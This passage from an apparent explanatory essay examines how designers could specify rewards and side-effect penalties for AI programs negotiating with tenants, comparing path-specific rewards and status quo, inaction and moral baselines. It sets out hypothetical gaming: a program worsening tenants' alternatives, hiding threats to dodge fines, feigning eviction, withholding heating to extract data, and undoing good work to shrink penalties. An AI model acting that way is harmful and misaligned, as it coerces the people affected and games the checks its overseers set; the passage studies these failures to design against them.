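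To score the recruiting program this way, its designers would estimate how the tenant would have answered if the outside option had stayed the same.

| What the program does | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $800 | $200 | $200 |
| Spends $100 to worsen the outside option, then pays $200 | $700 | −$100 |

The tenant would have turned down $200 if the outside option had not changed, so the program gets no credit for an agreement and has wasted $100. A fine for recorded threats encouraged the program to use less visible methods. Under this test, it gains nothing by worsening the outside option, whether or not its method leaves a trace.

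The scores are only as good as the designers' estimates of what tenants would have said. They would also have to guard against manipulation of the tenant's beliefs, since a program could falsely suggest that an eviction was coming without changing any real alternative. Because the method removes only a motive, the program might still raise a tenant's rent by accident, or seek out tenants who are already about to lose their homes and offer them very little.

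A path-specific objective can also rule out legitimate bargaining. A strike works by making an employer's alternatives worse, so a program negotiating for a union would get no credit for organising a strike if its designers had excluded gains made by worsening those alternatives.

### Penalties and the choice of baseline

It may be simpler to charge the program for any harm it does to a tenant's alternatives. If the charge is a dollar for each dollar of harm, worsening those alternatives by $600 cuts the program's reward from $700 to $100, so it does better by paying the full $800. Any charge above about 83 cents per dollar of harm would be enough.

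To calculate the charge, designers have to choose what to compare the tenant's alternatives with. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind examined this choice in work that began in 2018 on penalties for an agent's side effects. A status quo baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, and an inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The two baselines give different results for several familiar cases when applied to what happens after someone refuses. The last row is a new case about a program that runs a building's heating and has to switch it on each day.

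| What happens after a refusal | Status quo baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Robber shoots the victim | Penalty | Penalty |
| Surgeon's patient dies of appendicitis | Penalty | No penalty |
| Slave owner beats the slave, as he does every morning | No penalty | Penalty |
| Donor stops supporting the college | Penalty | No penalty |
| Program leaves the heating off | Penalty | No penalty |

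This repeats the dispute about threats and offers. The status quo baseline resembles the statistical one, since it treats the slave's usual beatings as normal and the end of the donor's gifts as a loss. It suits the surgeon's case even less, because it ignores that the patient was already getting worse. Penalizing an agent for every change since the start would also give it a reason to interfere with other people's plans, for example by stopping a neighbour from selling their house.

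The inaction baseline is close to Frankfurt's idea of subtracting the proposer's contribution. It works well in the surgeon and slave owner cases, but an agent that people depend on can do great harm by doing nothing. The heating program could threaten to leave the heating off unless tenants handed over their personal data, and it would incur no penalty for carrying out the threat. If the penalty counts improvements as well as harms, the agent also has a reason to undo improvements it has made. After finding a tenant a cheaper flat, it could reduce its penalty by making the deal fall through.

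Another version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given what has already happened. This removes the reason to undo good work, but it lets past mistreatment lower the baseline. Suppose the recruiting program spends $100 to make a tenant's outside option permanently $600 worse and pays a one-time $600 penalty. If it then saves $600 on each of ten agreements with that tenant, it ends up $5,300 ahead. Stevens's highwayman lowered the traveller's baseline similarly.

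On each baseline, the donor and the heating program get the same result, because each stops providing something that people were used to receiving. But the tenants have paid for their heating, while the donor owes the college nothing. A designer could separate the two cases by using the moral baseline, which defines "doing nothing" as continuing to do whatever the agent is obliged to do. The designer would then have to list the agent's obligations.
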